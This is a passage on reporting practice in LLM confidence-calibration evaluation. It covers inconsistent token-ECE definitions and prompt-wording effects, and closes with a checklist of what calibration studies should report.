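Papers often leave out the information needed to judge these comparisons. *Ask Which, Not How Good* audited 628 papers. Human coders found that only 16.7% stated whether the evaluation was run more than once, and automated coding gave 20.0%.

The definition of confidence can matter as much as repeated measurement. For multiple-choice questions, some researchers use the raw probability of the chosen letter, while others divide it by the total probability of all the valid letters. Both call the resulting calibration error token ECE. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, the two versions of token ECE differed by 0.149 on average, and in one case by 0.825.

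The same study shows why failures to read a model's confidence should be counted separately for each wording. Under one paraphrase, Mistral 7B gave a readable number on only 0.2% of items in a sentiment test. Averaging over wordings and tests would give a moderate-looking 60% to 70%.

The list below combines Kim and Kang's checklist for comparing stated and token confidence with what repeated readings require. A report should give:

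- the claim, including whether it concerns single readings or averages, and whether it extends to other questions or wordings
- the model version, the test dates, the sampling settings and whether any service could return stored replies
- the full prompt that produced the answers and the full request for confidence, with its response scale
- for token confidence, the exact text before the answer and the rule for combining or normalising probabilities
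- the rule for marking answers correct, the treatment of refusals, and the number of unreadable replies for each model and wording
- the number of questions, wordings and runs, and whether the answers stayed fixed between readings
- accuracy, the Brier score of single readings, AUROC, and ECE with its bins
- the average within-item variance and the reliability coefficient, with the facets that count as error
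- a paired interval for each difference between models or methods, stating what the bootstrap resampled
- the individual readings and correctness labels, so that others can recompute the scores for a different use
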